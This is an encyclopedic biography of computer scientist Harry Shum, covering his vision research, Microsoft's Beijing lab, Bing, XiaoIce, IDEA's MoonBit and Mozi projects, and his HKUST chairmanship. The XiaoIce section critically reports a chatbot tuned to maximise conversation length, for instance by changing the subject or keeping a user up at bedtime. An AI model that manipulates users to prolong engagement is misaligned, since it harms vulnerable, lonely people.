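# Harry Shum: computer vision researcher, Microsoft executive and chairman of the HKUST Council

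## Education and research in computer vision, to 2007

Harry Shum (born 1966) is a computer scientist who spent almost 24 years at Microsoft, first as a computer vision researcher and finally as the executive in charge of its artificial intelligence products and research labs. He publishes his scientific papers as Heung-Yeung Shum, the Cantonese form of 沈向洋; in mainland China he goes by the Mandarin form, Shen Xiangyang. He helped start Microsoft's research lab in Beijing in 1998, ran it from 2004 to 2007, then led engineering for the Bing search engine, and left the company in early 2020. Since then he has taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founded a research institute in Shenzhen, the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA). In March 2023 he became chairman of the Council that governs the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST).

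### Nanjing, Hong Kong, Pittsburgh

Shum took his bachelor's degree at Southeast University in Nanjing, formerly the Nanjing Institute of Technology, according to HKUST's *Prof. Harry Heung-Yeung SHUM*. He then took an MPhil in electrical and electronic engineering, in 1991 according to the University of Hong Kong's *Dr Harry SHUM Heung Yeung*. In 1996 he earned a PhD in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition. He wrote the main papers behind his thesis with Reddy and Katsushi Ikeuchi, who was also at Carnegie Mellon.

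Accounts of his home town disagree. Deng (2015), in *Chinese play starring roles at Microsoft*, gives his birthplace as Nanjing, while Elizabeth May, in a short notice for a Carnegie Mellon magazine in 2011, writes that he left "his hometown of Shanghai" for Pittsburgh. He may have lived in both cities, but Nanjing has the better support. May's notice is also imprecise about his career, since it omits his years in Hong Kong and treats him as having stayed in the United States for two decades, when he had spent much of that time working in Beijing.

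Shum's field lies between computer vision, which recovers facts about a scene from pictures, such as the shapes of objects or the camera's position, and computer graphics, which produces pictures from a description of a scene. In the mid-1990s, anyone who wanted a realistic virtual room usually had to build that description by hand, which was slow and rarely convincing. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling from Reality*, Shum (1996) set out to make a computer build it from images. Over the next few years he still aimed for realistic scenes but relied less and less on a full 3D model.

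### A 3D model from partial scans

The core of the thesis goes back to a technical report from December 1993, *Principal Component Analysis with Missing Data and Its Application to Object Modeling* (Shum, Ikeuchi and Reddy, 1993). The report uses range images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. One range image shows only the near side of an object, so a complete model takes several, and the computer has to work out how they fit together. Most earlier systems estimated the movement between views one and two, then between two and three, and so on, so an early error threw off the alignment of every later view.

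The method in the 1993 report fits all the views at once. The report's running example is a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve flat faces, scanned from four sides with six faces visible each time. Three numbers give the direction a face points (its surface normal), and a fourth gives its distance from the origin. With one column for each face and four rows for each view, these numbers form a matrix W with 16 rows and 12 columns, half of it blank.

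Every view shows the same twelve planes, only rotated and shifted, so if W were complete and free of noise, it would equal a product QP. The matrix P lists the twelve planes in one fixed coordinate system, and Q lists each view's rotation and shift. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the few patterns that account for most of a table, can recover these two factors from noisy data. Its standard form needs a full table, but half of W is missing.

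So Shum and colleagues look for the Q and P that minimise a weighted sum over all views f and faces p:

Σ γ_fp (W_fp − [QP]_fp)²

The weight γ_fp is 1 if face p is visible in view f and 0 if it is not. A value in between can mark a doubtful measurement, such as a face seen at a steep angle. Blank cells add nothing to the sum, so nobody has to guess their contents beforehand. The program holds Q fixed while it finds the best P, then holds P fixed while it finds the best Q, and repeats until the values settle. Each step is an ordinary least-squares problem, and in the experiments the values settled within several rounds. The final product QP has a value in every cell, including those that started out blank.

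In practice the program solves for rotations and surface normals first, then for shifts and distances. In the second stage, F views give 6F measured distances. The unknowns are three numbers for the shift of each view and one distance for each of the dodecahedron's 12 faces, or 3F + 12 in all. At least four views are therefore needed to have as many measurements as unknowns.

In tests on simulated data, pooling views improved accuracy. One face of the object appeared in 12 of 16 noisy views. With two views matched, its recovered direction was off by 18.2 degrees at the lower of two noise levels; with more views, the error fell to around 10 degrees. The group also rebuilt a toy house from real scans. But the method depends on software first dividing each scan into flat patches and matching them across views, and most objects are not made of flat patches. In *An integral approach to free-form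 object modeling* (1997), Shum, Hebert and colleagues extended the method to smooth objects. They resampled each scan so that points on curved surfaces could be matched, then ran the same kind of weighted fit.

### Panoramas from a hand-held camera

Shum joined Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, in 1996 and began working on image-based rendering, which creates new views of a scene from photographs, with little or no 3D model. The simplest case is a panorama, where the viewer can look around and zoom but cannot move through the scene. Most stitching programs of the time produced cylindrical panoramas and required a carefully controlled pan, typically with the camera on a levelled tripod. Shum and his colleague Richard Szeliski removed the need for a tripod in their 1997 paper, *Creating Full View Panoramic Image Mosaics and Environment Maps*.

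Their method rests on a fact about cameras that turn without moving. Let V be a matrix that encodes the focal length and R_k the rotation of the camera for photograph k. Up to a scale factor, the matrix that carries a pixel of photograph l to its place in photograph k is

M = V R_k R_l⁻¹ V⁻¹

Read from the right, it turns the pixel into a ray leaving the camera, undoes the rotation of photograph l, applies the rotation of photograph k and turns the ray back into a pixel. Earlier programs that allowed free rotation instead estimated a general perspective distortion, which has eight unknowns, compared with three for a rotation. Their search converged slowly and sometimes got stuck at a wrong answer. The program starts from a guess, warps one picture onto the other and adds up the squared differences in brightness where they overlap. It then solves for the small change in the three angles that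 should reduce the total, and repeats.

All this assumes a known focal length, which a casual photographer does not have. Szeliski and Shum get a first estimate from some of the eight-number alignments. To improve it, they register the same picture at the start and end of a full-circle sequence and measure the gap between the two copies. In an example with 24 pictures, a focal length of 510 left a gap of 32 degrees, although neighbouring pictures looked well aligned everywhere else. Multiplying the estimate by (360 − 32)/360 gives about 465, close to the 468 that closed the gap. They spread any remaining rotation error evenly across the sequence.

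They stitched a conference room from 75 hand-held photographs and mapped the result onto a cube so that ordinary 3D graphics software could display it. The geometry is exact only if the camera's optical centre stays fixed. When it moves, nearby objects shift against the background and leave ghosts in the mosaic. A panorama of the Space Shuttle's flight deck, made from 14 hand-held pictures that an astronaut took, needed an extra step to remove the ghosts by warping each picture locally.

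### How many photographs a scene needs

To let a viewer move through a scene as well as look around, a system needs photographs from many positions. One approach, the light field, places cameras on a regular grid and assembles each new view from the rays they captured. Early systems avoided visual errors by using far more photographs than necessary. In *Plenoptic Sampling* (2000), Chai, Tong and colleagues worked out the minimum number needed. Shum was the last of the paper's four authors. The title refers to the plenoptic function, a complete record of the light passing through every point in every direction.

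When a camera moves sideways by a distance t, a point at depth z shifts in the picture by ft/z, where f is the focal length, so near points shift more than far ones. When the same row of pixels from successive camera positions is stacked, each point in the scene appears as a slanted line, and the slant depends only on depth. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into its component frequencies, maps everything at one depth onto a single line through the origin. A scene with many depths therefore fills a wedge between the lines for the nearest and farthest depths, and complicated shapes between those depths do not widen it.

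Photographing only at intervals creates repeated copies of this wedge, and the copies crowd together as the cameras move apart. Where they overlap, the rendered view shows errors such as double edges. The largest safe spacing is the one at which the copies just fit side by side:

Δt_max = 1 / (K f h), where h = 1/z_min − 1/z_max

K is the highest frequency of detail in the pictures. It can be at most 1/(2 × pixel size), or one cycle for every two pixels.

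For a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a scene between 2 and 10 metres away, K is 0.5 and h is 1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4 per metre, so the spacing is 1/(0.5 × 1,000 × 0.4) = 1/200 of a metre, or 5 millimetres. This can be checked from the shifts between neighbouring cameras, which are 2.5 pixels for the nearest point and 0.5 for the farthest. A program that treats the whole scene as lying at one depth, with a shift of 1.5 pixels, is therefore wrong by at most one pixel. That best single depth is about 3.3 metres, much nearer than the scene's midpoint at 6 metres.

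A spacing of five millimetres means taking some 40,000 photographs for each square metre of camera positions. Rough knowledge of depth reduces that number. If the program sorts the scene into N depth layers, the permitted spacing grows N times, so eight layers would allow 4 centimetres here and cut the number of photographs by a factor of 64. Chai and colleagues tested this on a tabletop scene, for which their theory required 124 × 124 images with a single layer but only 16 × 16 with eight. The 16 × 16 version rendered cleanly, while a conventional light field of 48 × 48 images still showed double edges along a wall. The analysis assumes matte surfaces, which look the same from every side, and Chai and colleagues concede that shiny ones would probably need more pictures. Their work replaced a rule of thumb with a number and showed how many photographs could be saved by knowing a scene's geometry,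 which Shum had worked hard to recover in his thesis.

### The Beijing lab

*Plenoptic Sampling* came from Microsoft Research China, a lab less than two years old. Microsoft (1998) announced the lab on 4 November 1998, with five employees, a plan to reach 100 and an estimated $80 million to spend over six years. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who, like Shum, had been a doctoral student of Reddy's. Shum was a founding member and rose through the posts of research manager and assistant managing director.

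The better-supported date for Shum's move to Beijing is late 1998, given in South China University of Technology's *SHEN Xiangyang*. HKUST also gives 1998, but Deng gives 1999. The discrepancy is easy to explain, because Microsoft (1998), in a notice published the day after the announcement, set the official start of operations for the following January.

Recruiting was a large part of the early work. Shum persuaded Baining Guo, a graphics researcher, to leave a successful career at Intel. In Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* (2018), Guo recalled Shum insisting that the lab would do the best research or none, and would take on very few projects. The article, written for the lab's twentieth anniversary, calls Shum the lab's founder and doesn't mention Lee, so it is more reliable on Shum's recruiting than on who was in charge.

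The lab became Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) in 2001, according to Microsoft's timeline. Shum was its managing director from 2004 to 2007, following Lee and then Ya-Qin Zhang. In an interview, *A Microsoft Man on a Mission in China* (Taft, 2006), he said that few senior researchers would move to Beijing with a family, so the lab had hired young people in China and trained them. More than 2,000 people, mostly graduate students, had interned there by then. He said that about 120 of the lab's technologies had gone into Microsoft products, including handwriting recognition for the Tablet PC, and that more than 40 others were on the way. The lab also worked with China's Ministry of Education on a programme to train faculty and support 35 new software colleges.

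In research, the high point of his tenure was probably 2005, when the lab had nine papers at SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference, which Microsoft describes as a record for a single institution. By the lab's tenth anniversary, a year after Shum had left the post, Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10* (2008) reported about 350 full-time researchers and engineers, some 3,000 papers and more than 250 technologies transferred. These are mostly the company's own counts and include work under three other directors, and a "technology" could be anything from a minor component to the core of a product. The lab's alumni may matter more. Microsoft put their number at around 7,000 in 2018, and Guo repeated a claim, without a count to support it, that over half of China's technology leaders had come from the lab.

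Shum had also added web search and data mining to the lab's research in mid-2004. By January 2006 he was telling Taft that Microsoft would catch up with Google on the relevance of search results "in a matter of months". In 2007 he became the corporate vice president responsible for building Microsoft's search engine.

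## Running Bing and Microsoft's AI research, 2007 to 2020

From 2007 Shum was mainly an executive. He kept the search engine job until late 2013, when he became executive vice president for Technology and Research. On 29 September 2016 he took charge of a new division, the AI and Research Group, which combined Microsoft's research labs with products such as Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft announced his departure on 13 November 2019, and his last day was 1 February 2020.

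### Bing and the race with Google

Before anyone types a query, a search engine runs a program called a crawler, which follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. Other software turns the copies into an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. When someone enters a query, the engine looks up the matching pages and ranks them. Ranking is the hard part, because a common query can match millions of pages and most people read only the first few results. The engine scores each page on many measurable clues, called signals, such as how many other sites link to it, and combines the scores.

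By February 2011 Bing used more than 1,000 signals, Shum wrote in the Bing blog post *Thoughts on search quality* (2011). One was clickstream data, a record of where people went on the web, from customers who had agreed to share it. Deng credits much of the improvement in Bing's results to Xuedong Huang, Bing's architect from 2009 to 2014, who applied large-scale machine learning to ranking and to working out what a user wanted. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, dated a big jump in relevance to October 2010, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing, Google Battle Hints at Intensifying Search Competition*.

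Shum wrote his post in response to Google's accusation that Bing copied its search results. Google's engineers had planted fake results for made-up queries, and some of them appeared on Bing a few weeks later. On the day of the post, Shum sat on a panel with Matt Cutts of Google, who confronted him with screenshots. Shum called the matches outliers and denied copying, but Cutts replied that Google had also found overlaps in popular queries, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*.

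Shum's explanation is plausible for the planted queries. No ordinary page contains a made-up word, so nearly all of the 1,000 signals are blank and a few clicks can decide the ranking. But those clicks were on Google's results, so Bing was learning something from Google's work, even if the effect on an ordinary query was small. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts wrote that he did not believe Bing was "purely piggybacking" on Google.

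In 2006 Shum expected Microsoft to match Google's relevance within months. If it did, few users switched as a result. In June 2009, the month Microsoft relaunched its search engine as Bing, it had 8.4% of US searches, against 65.0% for Google and 19.6% for Yahoo, according to the measurement firm Comscore (2009). Microsoft planned a search partnership with Yahoo mainly because of its distant third place, according to AP's *Bing rings up search gains, dinging Google, Yahoo* (2009). In December 2013, as Shum left Bing, Comscore (2014) put Microsoft at 18.2%, Google at 67.3% and Yahoo at 10.8%.

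Microsoft's share had more than doubled, but Yahoo lost almost as much as Microsoft gained. Their combined share rose from 28% to 29% in four and a half years, while Google's rose 2.3 points. Yahoo had switched to Bing's results in 2010, so much of Bing's growth came from people reaching the same engine through a different website.

Microsoft's online business, which included the MSN portal and advertising as well as search, lost $617 million in the fiscal year to June 2007 and $2.39 billion in the year to June 2009, according to Microsoft's *Financial Review*. In the year to June 2011 it lost $2.65 billion on revenue of $2.68 billion, according to Microsoft's *Note 21*. The next year's loss of $8.12 billion included a $6.2 billion write-down, mostly on aQuantive, an advertising company that Microsoft had bought in 2007. Without the write-down, the loss was about $1.9 billion.

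Bing arguably never threatened Google but still became a decent business. The loss fell to $1.3 billion in the year to June 2013, partly because revenue per search rose and payments for traffic fell, according to Microsoft's *FY13 Q4*. In October 2015 Microsoft told investors that Bing had made a profit in the latest quarter, on revenue of more than $1 billion. Shum had left Bing almost two years earlier, but the losses had started to shrink while he ran its engineering.

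### Research beside products

Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, announced Shum's promotion in an email to staff on 13 November 2013, *New Roles for Eric Rudder and Harry Shum*. The change took effect in mid-December, which may be why some biographies date it to 2014. Shum took over from Eric Rudder, and Bing's engineering leaders reported temporarily to Qi Lu, another senior executive. Besides Microsoft Research, the job covered the Trustworthy Computing and technology policy groups, according to TechRadar's *Who's who at Microsoft (and what they're doing next)*. Ballmer chose Shum because he had run both a lab and a product. He wanted Shum to pursue long-range research while moving more of it into Microsoft's products.

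In September 2016, Microsoft took this idea further by putting its research labs in the same division as three product teams: Information Platform, Cortana and Bing, and Ambient Computing and Robotics (Microsoft, 2016). The division also included a unit called New Experiences and Technologies, which tried to turn research into new businesses. Shum said that bringing research and engineering closer together would get new technology to customers faster. Microsoft planned to use AI in assistants such as Cortana, existing programs such as Office, services that outside developers could build on, and the underlying data centres.

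A research lab separate from product teams can work for years on a question with no obvious use, but its results may never reach a product. Combining the two makes it easier to hand over results, but researchers may start choosing their work to suit the next release. Microsoft partly addressed this in July 2017 by creating Microsoft Research AI, a hub inside its research organisation for harder problems. It was meant to reunite fields that had drifted apart, such as machine learning, perception and language processing. One early project was machine reading, in which software finds answers in long documents, for example for a doctor short of time.

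Microsoft said the division had more than 5,000 people at the start and about 7,500 ten months later (Microsoft, 2017). Some of that growth may come from counting differently. The first announcement is unclear about whether the 5,000 included the research labs, and the later one adds Azure Machine Learning, a cloud service, to the list of teams.

The group's best-known research result was in speech recognition. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers tested a system on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was 5.9%. Professional transcribers had the same rate, and the researchers announced "human parity". Within months IBM researchers gave the same test to more careful transcribers and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, which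 Microsoft's system reached in August 2017. The result was an advance, but it covered one kind of call in one language, and the human error rate depended on how carefully the transcribers worked.

Cortana, the first product in Microsoft's four-part plan, failed despite better speech recognition. Microsoft closed Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and dropped the Windows app in 2023. People mostly use such assistants on phones, and Microsoft had largely given up making phones by the time Shum's group took Cortana over. iPhone and Android users had to install it alongside an assistant already on their phones, which probably hurt Cortana more than any weakness in the software.

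### How XiaoIce picks a reply

Microsoft designed Cortana to finish tasks quickly, but it meant XiaoIce ("Little Ice"), a chatbot it launched in China on 29 May 2014, to keep people talking. The designers wanted a companion with which users would form long-term emotional connections. Versions followed in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia, though the first American one, Tay, lasted only briefly.

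Two papers Shum co-wrote about XiaoIce give very different figures for its audience. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reported more than 100 million unique users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) listed 500 million "active users" for August 2017 and 660 million for July 2018. It defined "active" as subscribed, so these larger figures probably include many people who had stopped talking to XiaoIce.

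Zhou and colleagues explain that the software starts producing a reply by rewriting the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. If the conversation has been about the singer Ashin, for instance, "him" becomes "Ashin". Classifiers then label the topic, the user's mood and opinion, and the purpose of the message, such as a greeting or a request. These labels, together with profile details such as the user's age and interests, form a list of numbers, e_Q. A set of rules turns this into a second list, e_R, which describes the kind of reply wanted, such as a cheerful one on the same topic.

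XiaoIce's replies also have to fit a persona. For the Chinese version, the team collected conversations from millions of people and marked users as "desired" if they didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" users were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, affectionate and funny.

A controller then selects which part of the system should answer. A photograph goes to a module that comments on images, and a very unhappy message can trigger a comforting routine, which ran in more than 50 million sessions. The system had 230 such skills by 2018, but most ordinary conversation goes to Core Chat, which collects possible replies from three sources.

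The main source is a database of messages paired with the replies they received, at first from social networks and forums and later from XiaoIce's own conversations. The software searches it for messages like the new one and retrieves up to 400 replies. About 70% of what XiaoIce sent came from its own past conversations. For unfamiliar topics, a neural network writes up to 20 more candidates, word by word. To keep them in character, it first combines the two lists into

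v = σ(W_Qᵀ e_Q + W_Rᵀ e_R)

W_Q and W_R are weights learned from past conversations, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses v at every word, so the same question can get different answers depending on who asks. The third source is a store of sentences from lectures and news reports. The software looks up related topics, such as the Great Wall for a question about Beijing, and retrieves up to 400 sentences that mention them.

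A ranking program then scores each candidate on how well it fits the last message, the conversation as a whole, and the mood and persona in e_R. For replies from the paired database, it also scores how closely the message paired with the reply resembles the user's new one. The system picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. If none do, it uses a stock line, preferably one that invites the user to continue.

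In a test on about 4,000 conversations, three human judges rated replies from 0 to 2. Database search alone averaged 0.87, the neural network alone 0.40, and the two together 1.09. Two-thirds of the network's replies scored zero when it was used alone, but it was useful because it could supply a reply when the database had no good match. Modern chatbots generate nearly everything they write, so this part of the design is now dated, though the choice of what to optimise is less so.

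### Turns per session

A social chatbot is meant to be a companion, so engineers cannot judge it by whether it completes a task such as booking the right flight. Shum and colleagues instead proposed measuring conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a conversation ends, reasoning that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it. They expected one turn for web search, one to three for a personal assistant and ten or more for a social chatbot.

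Zhou and colleagues modelled conversation with the chatbot XiaoIce as a Markov decision process, in which a program repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. The reward was the number of turns per session. A bot could easily inflate this number by answering everything with a vague question. They tried to prevent this by averaging over one to six months, since users would tire of such a bot and stop coming back. They also accepted skills that shortened conversations, such as switching on a lamp, if these made people more attached to XiaoIce over time. In practice they worked by trial and error, testing changes on live users and tracking both conversation length and the number of users.

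XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session at its launch and 23 by August 2016, and it stayed at 23 through two more generations. In the team's own study, conversations between people averaged 9.

The measure counts hours of talk as success whether the conversation helps the person or the person is lonely and finds it hard to stop. The training data has the same problem. Human labellers gave the top score to replies likely to keep a conversation going. For a user with a stomach ache, a question about drinking hot water scored 1, while an invitation to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2. Another component changed the subject when a user seemed bored, which added half a turn to the average. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a man says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce brings up a song and keeps him talking.

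Users' attachment to the chatbot could also make money. In Japan, the local version, Rinna, chatted with a hungry user about biscuits until he asked for a coupon, which a grocery store supplied. Shum and colleagues report that such coupons led to purchases far more often than the store's usual advertising did.

In a section on ethics, Zhou and colleagues warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They say users should stay in control unless they seem likely to harm themselves or others, for instance by talking to nobody but XiaoIce. They cut off each session after 30 minutes to force a short break, and the software can suggest sleep to someone who starts a long conversation at 2 a.m. They also want XiaoIce to help users connect with other people, and they want users always to know whether they are talking to a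 machine.

These are sensible rules, but the design often worked against them. A break of a few minutes does little for someone who comes straight back, and the longest recorded conversation ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it replies that he will find out by chatting more. Over two months he goes from testing its features to preferring it whenever he needs someone to talk to, which Zhou and colleagues present as a success. It may have been one for him, but the two papers' main evidence that XiaoIce did people good is favourable user feedback and the length of the conversations, and whether long conversations are good for users is what is in dispute. A better test would have compared users' loneliness and contact with friends before and after they started using XiaoIce, ideally against similar people who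 didn't use it.

### Leaving Microsoft

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, took over Shum's duties as soon as the company announced his departure, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft's head of AI and research to leave the company*. Scott had previously run engineering and operations at LinkedIn. Shum was to stay until February and then advise Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

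In a letter to employees, Shum called leaving "the toughest decision of my life" and wrote that he wanted new challenges "beyond Microsoft and beyond business". He gave no details of his plans. Mo (2019), in *Microsoft AI Chief Harry Shum Resigns*, described him as the company's informal ambassador to China. In 2016 he became vice president of a joint venture between Microsoft and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes defence and security products.

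## Tsinghua, IDEA, HKUST and honours

About a month after his last day at Microsoft, Shum began a new term as an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, a part-time post with no role in running the university. *Former Microsoft AI head renews term with Tsinghua* (Wang, 2020) describes Tsinghua's first online ceremony, held on 5 March 2020. The university's president presented the appointment letter in Beijing while Shum watched from Seattle. Shum then gave a lecture on "Engineering Responsible AI".

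Wang dates Shum's first Tsinghua appointment to 2005, at the Institute for Advanced Study, but HKUST gives 2003. Both may be right if he first held a post elsewhere in the university. By March 2020 he had supervised 18 PhD students in computer science at Tsinghua, and he had worked full-time for Microsoft for nearly all of that period.

### A research institute in Shenzhen

Shum's main project after Microsoft was IDEA, which he founded in Shenzhen in 2020 to do research on AI and the digital economy and turn that research into products. He chairs its council, which directs the principal who runs the institute, according to HTCZ (2023), the website of a government technology zone on the border with Hong Kong. In November 2025 the acting principal was Guo Jian, who also led IDEA's centre for AI in finance, according to IDEA's *会议手册* (2025), a conference handbook. Other centres work on computer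 vision and robotics, basic software, and security, and a separate branch works on drones and other low-flying aircraft.

It is less clear who funds IDEA. labindex's *IDEA Lab*, an entry in an unsigned directory, mentions backing from Shenzhen's city government but gives no amount. This is weak evidence, though it fits with the fact that the Futian district government and its science bureau co-organised IDEA's first conference with the institute in 2021. IDEA has also set up three joint laboratories and nine "CTO Labs" with partners such as the property developer Vanke and the delivery company Meituan.

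IDEA presents its work at an annual conference. Shum spoke for nearly three hours at the sixth, on 24 November 2026, according to *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲，灵巧手是人类在AI面前最后的尊严* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The institute released the programming language MoonBit 1.0 and the drug discovery platform Mozi 2.0, and showed a prototype security device for AI agents. It also described a way to test urban drone routes without flying over a city, by overlaying a full-scale digital copy of Futian's towers on an open test site and flying real drones between the virtual buildings. An earlier IDEA project, a chip for protecting data during processing, led to a separate company that raised tens of millions of yuan.

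### MoonBit: a language for code written by AI

Zhang Hongbo's team at IDEA started MoonBit, a general-purpose programming language, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It is meant for the same kinds of work as Go or Java, but the team designed it for AI agents to write in. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so MoonBit includes two ways of making unread code safer to run.

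One is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. MoonBit's sandbox uses WebAssembly, or Wasm, a compact instruction format first developed for web browsers. A Wasm program gets its own block of memory and can open a file or contact a website only through functions that the surrounding software gives it. If an agent writes a program to add up a user's expenses, for example, the surrounding software can give it access to only the spreadsheet, so a bug or a malicious line can't reach the user's passwords. The sandbox starts in microseconds, so an agent could use a new one for every small task.

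A program in a sandbox can still give wrong answers, so MoonBit's other safeguard is formal verification. The developer writes down what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its result. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the assumption is that the list isn't empty. The result must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. An AI model then helps write a mathematical proof that the code meets these conditions for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a separate tool checks the proof and rejects it if it is faulty.

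The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could still contain an error. Zhang's team therefore also verifies the assembly code it produces, a readable form of those instructions.

The proof shows only that the code meets the conditions. If the developer forgets to require that the result be in the list, a function that always returns an enormous number can pass. Someone still has to read the conditions carefully, but they are often much shorter than the code. Formal verification is decades old, and its main drawback was that specialists took a very long time to write the proofs. If AI can do most of that work, the method becomes practical for far more software.

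The reported measurements all come from Zhang's team. In one test, the team had Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 write a database engine in MoonBit and in Rust, a language known for fast and safe programs. It ran the comparison three times with about 500 tests, more than 200 of them hidden from the model. According to 网易's *沈向洋刚讲了好多AI非共识啊* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, the two versions passed almost the same share of tests, and the MoonBit version used 12% fewer tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write and customers pay for.

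The test was small, with three runs of one program using one model, so the 12% gap could be due to chance. The similar pass rates are more interesting because the team estimates that the model's training data contained only 1% as much MoonBit code as Rust code, which should have been a serious handicap. In another test, on a project with hundreds of packages (reusable pieces of code), MoonBit compiled in a tenth of the time Rust took. That speed matters for agents because they often change a few lines, compile and try again.

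MoonBit's use has grown quickly. Its packages had nearly 10 million downloads in six months, and the number of available packages rose from about 2,500 at the start of 2026 to 36,000. Zhang expects the collection to match Rust's in size by early 2028 if this growth continues. The download and package counts probably overstate how many people depend on the language, since automated systems download the same packages repeatedly and AI can write new ones easily. Zhang said at the 2025 conference that MoonBit had more than 100,000 users.

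Some evidence of MoonBit's use is firmer. The team wrote 880,000 lines of it to build a set of tools for Office documents, Peking University teaches it in a graduate course, and at least one AI agent company outside China builds products with it. Zhang's team has also started a company, 月比特, to have agents deliver complete pieces of software.

### Mozi: faster molecular simulation

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein in the body, and how long it stays attached can matter as much as whether it fits. Proteins with similar structures may hold the same drug quite differently. Researchers study this with molecular dynamics, a simulation that repeatedly calculates the forces on every atom and moves each one a tiny distance. Each step typically covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating even a very short stretch of motion takes an enormous number of steps.

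Mozi 2.0 includes BioKinema, an AI model that predicts how a protein and a drug move together, including how the drug detaches. IDEA's team reported that BioKinema took less than a minute on a task that took 22 hours with conventional simulation, a speed-up of more than 1,000 times.

But the headline figure measures only speed, and a fast prediction must also be right to be useful. A stronger test would compare BioKinema's predictions with laboratory measurements of how long various drugs stay attached, preferably for proteins unlike those in its training data. Even a somewhat inaccurate model could help researchers sort through thousands of candidates, as long as they then simulated the best ones in full.

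The other new part, Mozi Auto Research, is an agent that proposes ways of modelling a problem and selects the promising ones. IDEA used it in a project with Nhwa Pharmaceutical on a long-acting medicine that releases its drug over 28 to 30 days. 智东西 reported that the team took one day to build a model of the drug's release that met the project's requirements. Each laboratory test of such a medicine can take a month, so a reliable model could save a lot of waiting.

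### Papers since 2020

Shum has also continued to co-author research papers, usually as the last author. In computer science, that position often goes to a senior member of the group, but it does not show who had the idea or did the work.

One of these papers, *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), came out of IDEA's work on object detection, in which software draws a labelled box around each thing in a picture. It improved a family of detectors called DETR, which start with a fixed set of "queries" that can each propose one box. Training pairs each real object with one query and teaches the rest to output "no object". The pairings keep changing early on, so the detector learns slowly.

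An earlier version, DN-DETR, sped this up by adding small errors to real boxes and training the detector to correct them. Zhang and colleagues added a second set of boxes with larger errors and trained the detector to reject those boxes. This taught it to choose the best of several nearby boxes instead of reporting the same object twice. They also chose better starting positions for the boxes and changed how corrections in one layer of the network affect the layer before.

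DINO scored 49.4 in average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, after 12 passes through the training data, 6 points more than DN-DETR. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places their boxes accurately and avoids false alarms. A larger version of DINO reached 63.3, the best result on COCO at the time, though it was smaller than its rivals and used less preliminary training data. Shum was the last of the paper's eight authors, who included Lei Zhang, the head of IDEA's vision centre. IDEA's vision team went on to build Grounding DINO and DINO-X, and labindex counts all three among the most widely used open-source detectors.

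*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), on which Shum is the last of six authors, is about teaching language models to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a model could learn to write long, careful solutions through reinforcement learning alone. In this training, the model attempts problems with known answers, and the choices that led to correct answers become more likely. DeepSeek had not released everything needed to repeat the work. Shum and his co-authors, led by Jingcheng Hu, published their code, data, settings and trained models, and looked for the simplest method that would work.

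They used a standard algorithm called PPO, which has to decide how much credit each word in a solution deserves. A second network estimates V_t, the reward it expects given the solution up to point t. Two settings, γ and λ, control how much later events count towards the credit. Hu and colleagues set both to 1, so that the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave

A_t = R − V_t

Here R is the final reward and A_t is the credit. Suppose R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and halfway through a solution the network predicts a reward of 0.3. The next word gets a credit of 0.7 if the final answer is correct and −0.3 if it is wrong. A simple program checks the answers. Hu and colleagues also dropped a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and found that training worked without it.

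They started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as one of DeepSeek's experiments and got better results on two mathematics tests and one test of graduate-level science, in a tenth of the training steps. This didn't necessarily take a tenth of the computation, because the number of attempted solutions per step can vary. The paper gave other researchers a working method and showed that several complications were unnecessary.

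### Chairing the HKUST Council

Shum was an adjunct member of HKUST's computer science department from 2000 to 2012. He returned in March 2023 as chairman of its Council. In January 2026, HKUST announced that Hong Kong's Chief Executive, John Lee, had reappointed him for three years from 6 March.

The position resembles chairing a company's board. Under the HKUST Ordinance, the law that set up the university, the Council is the supreme governing body and the president, Nancy Ip, is the "chief executive and academic officer". The Council makes the university's statutes, approves staff terms and appoints the president. The Senate plans courses and regulates teaching, research and examinations. According to HKUST's *About the Council*, the Council has 27 members and normally meets in full four times a year, and a standing committee acts between meetings.

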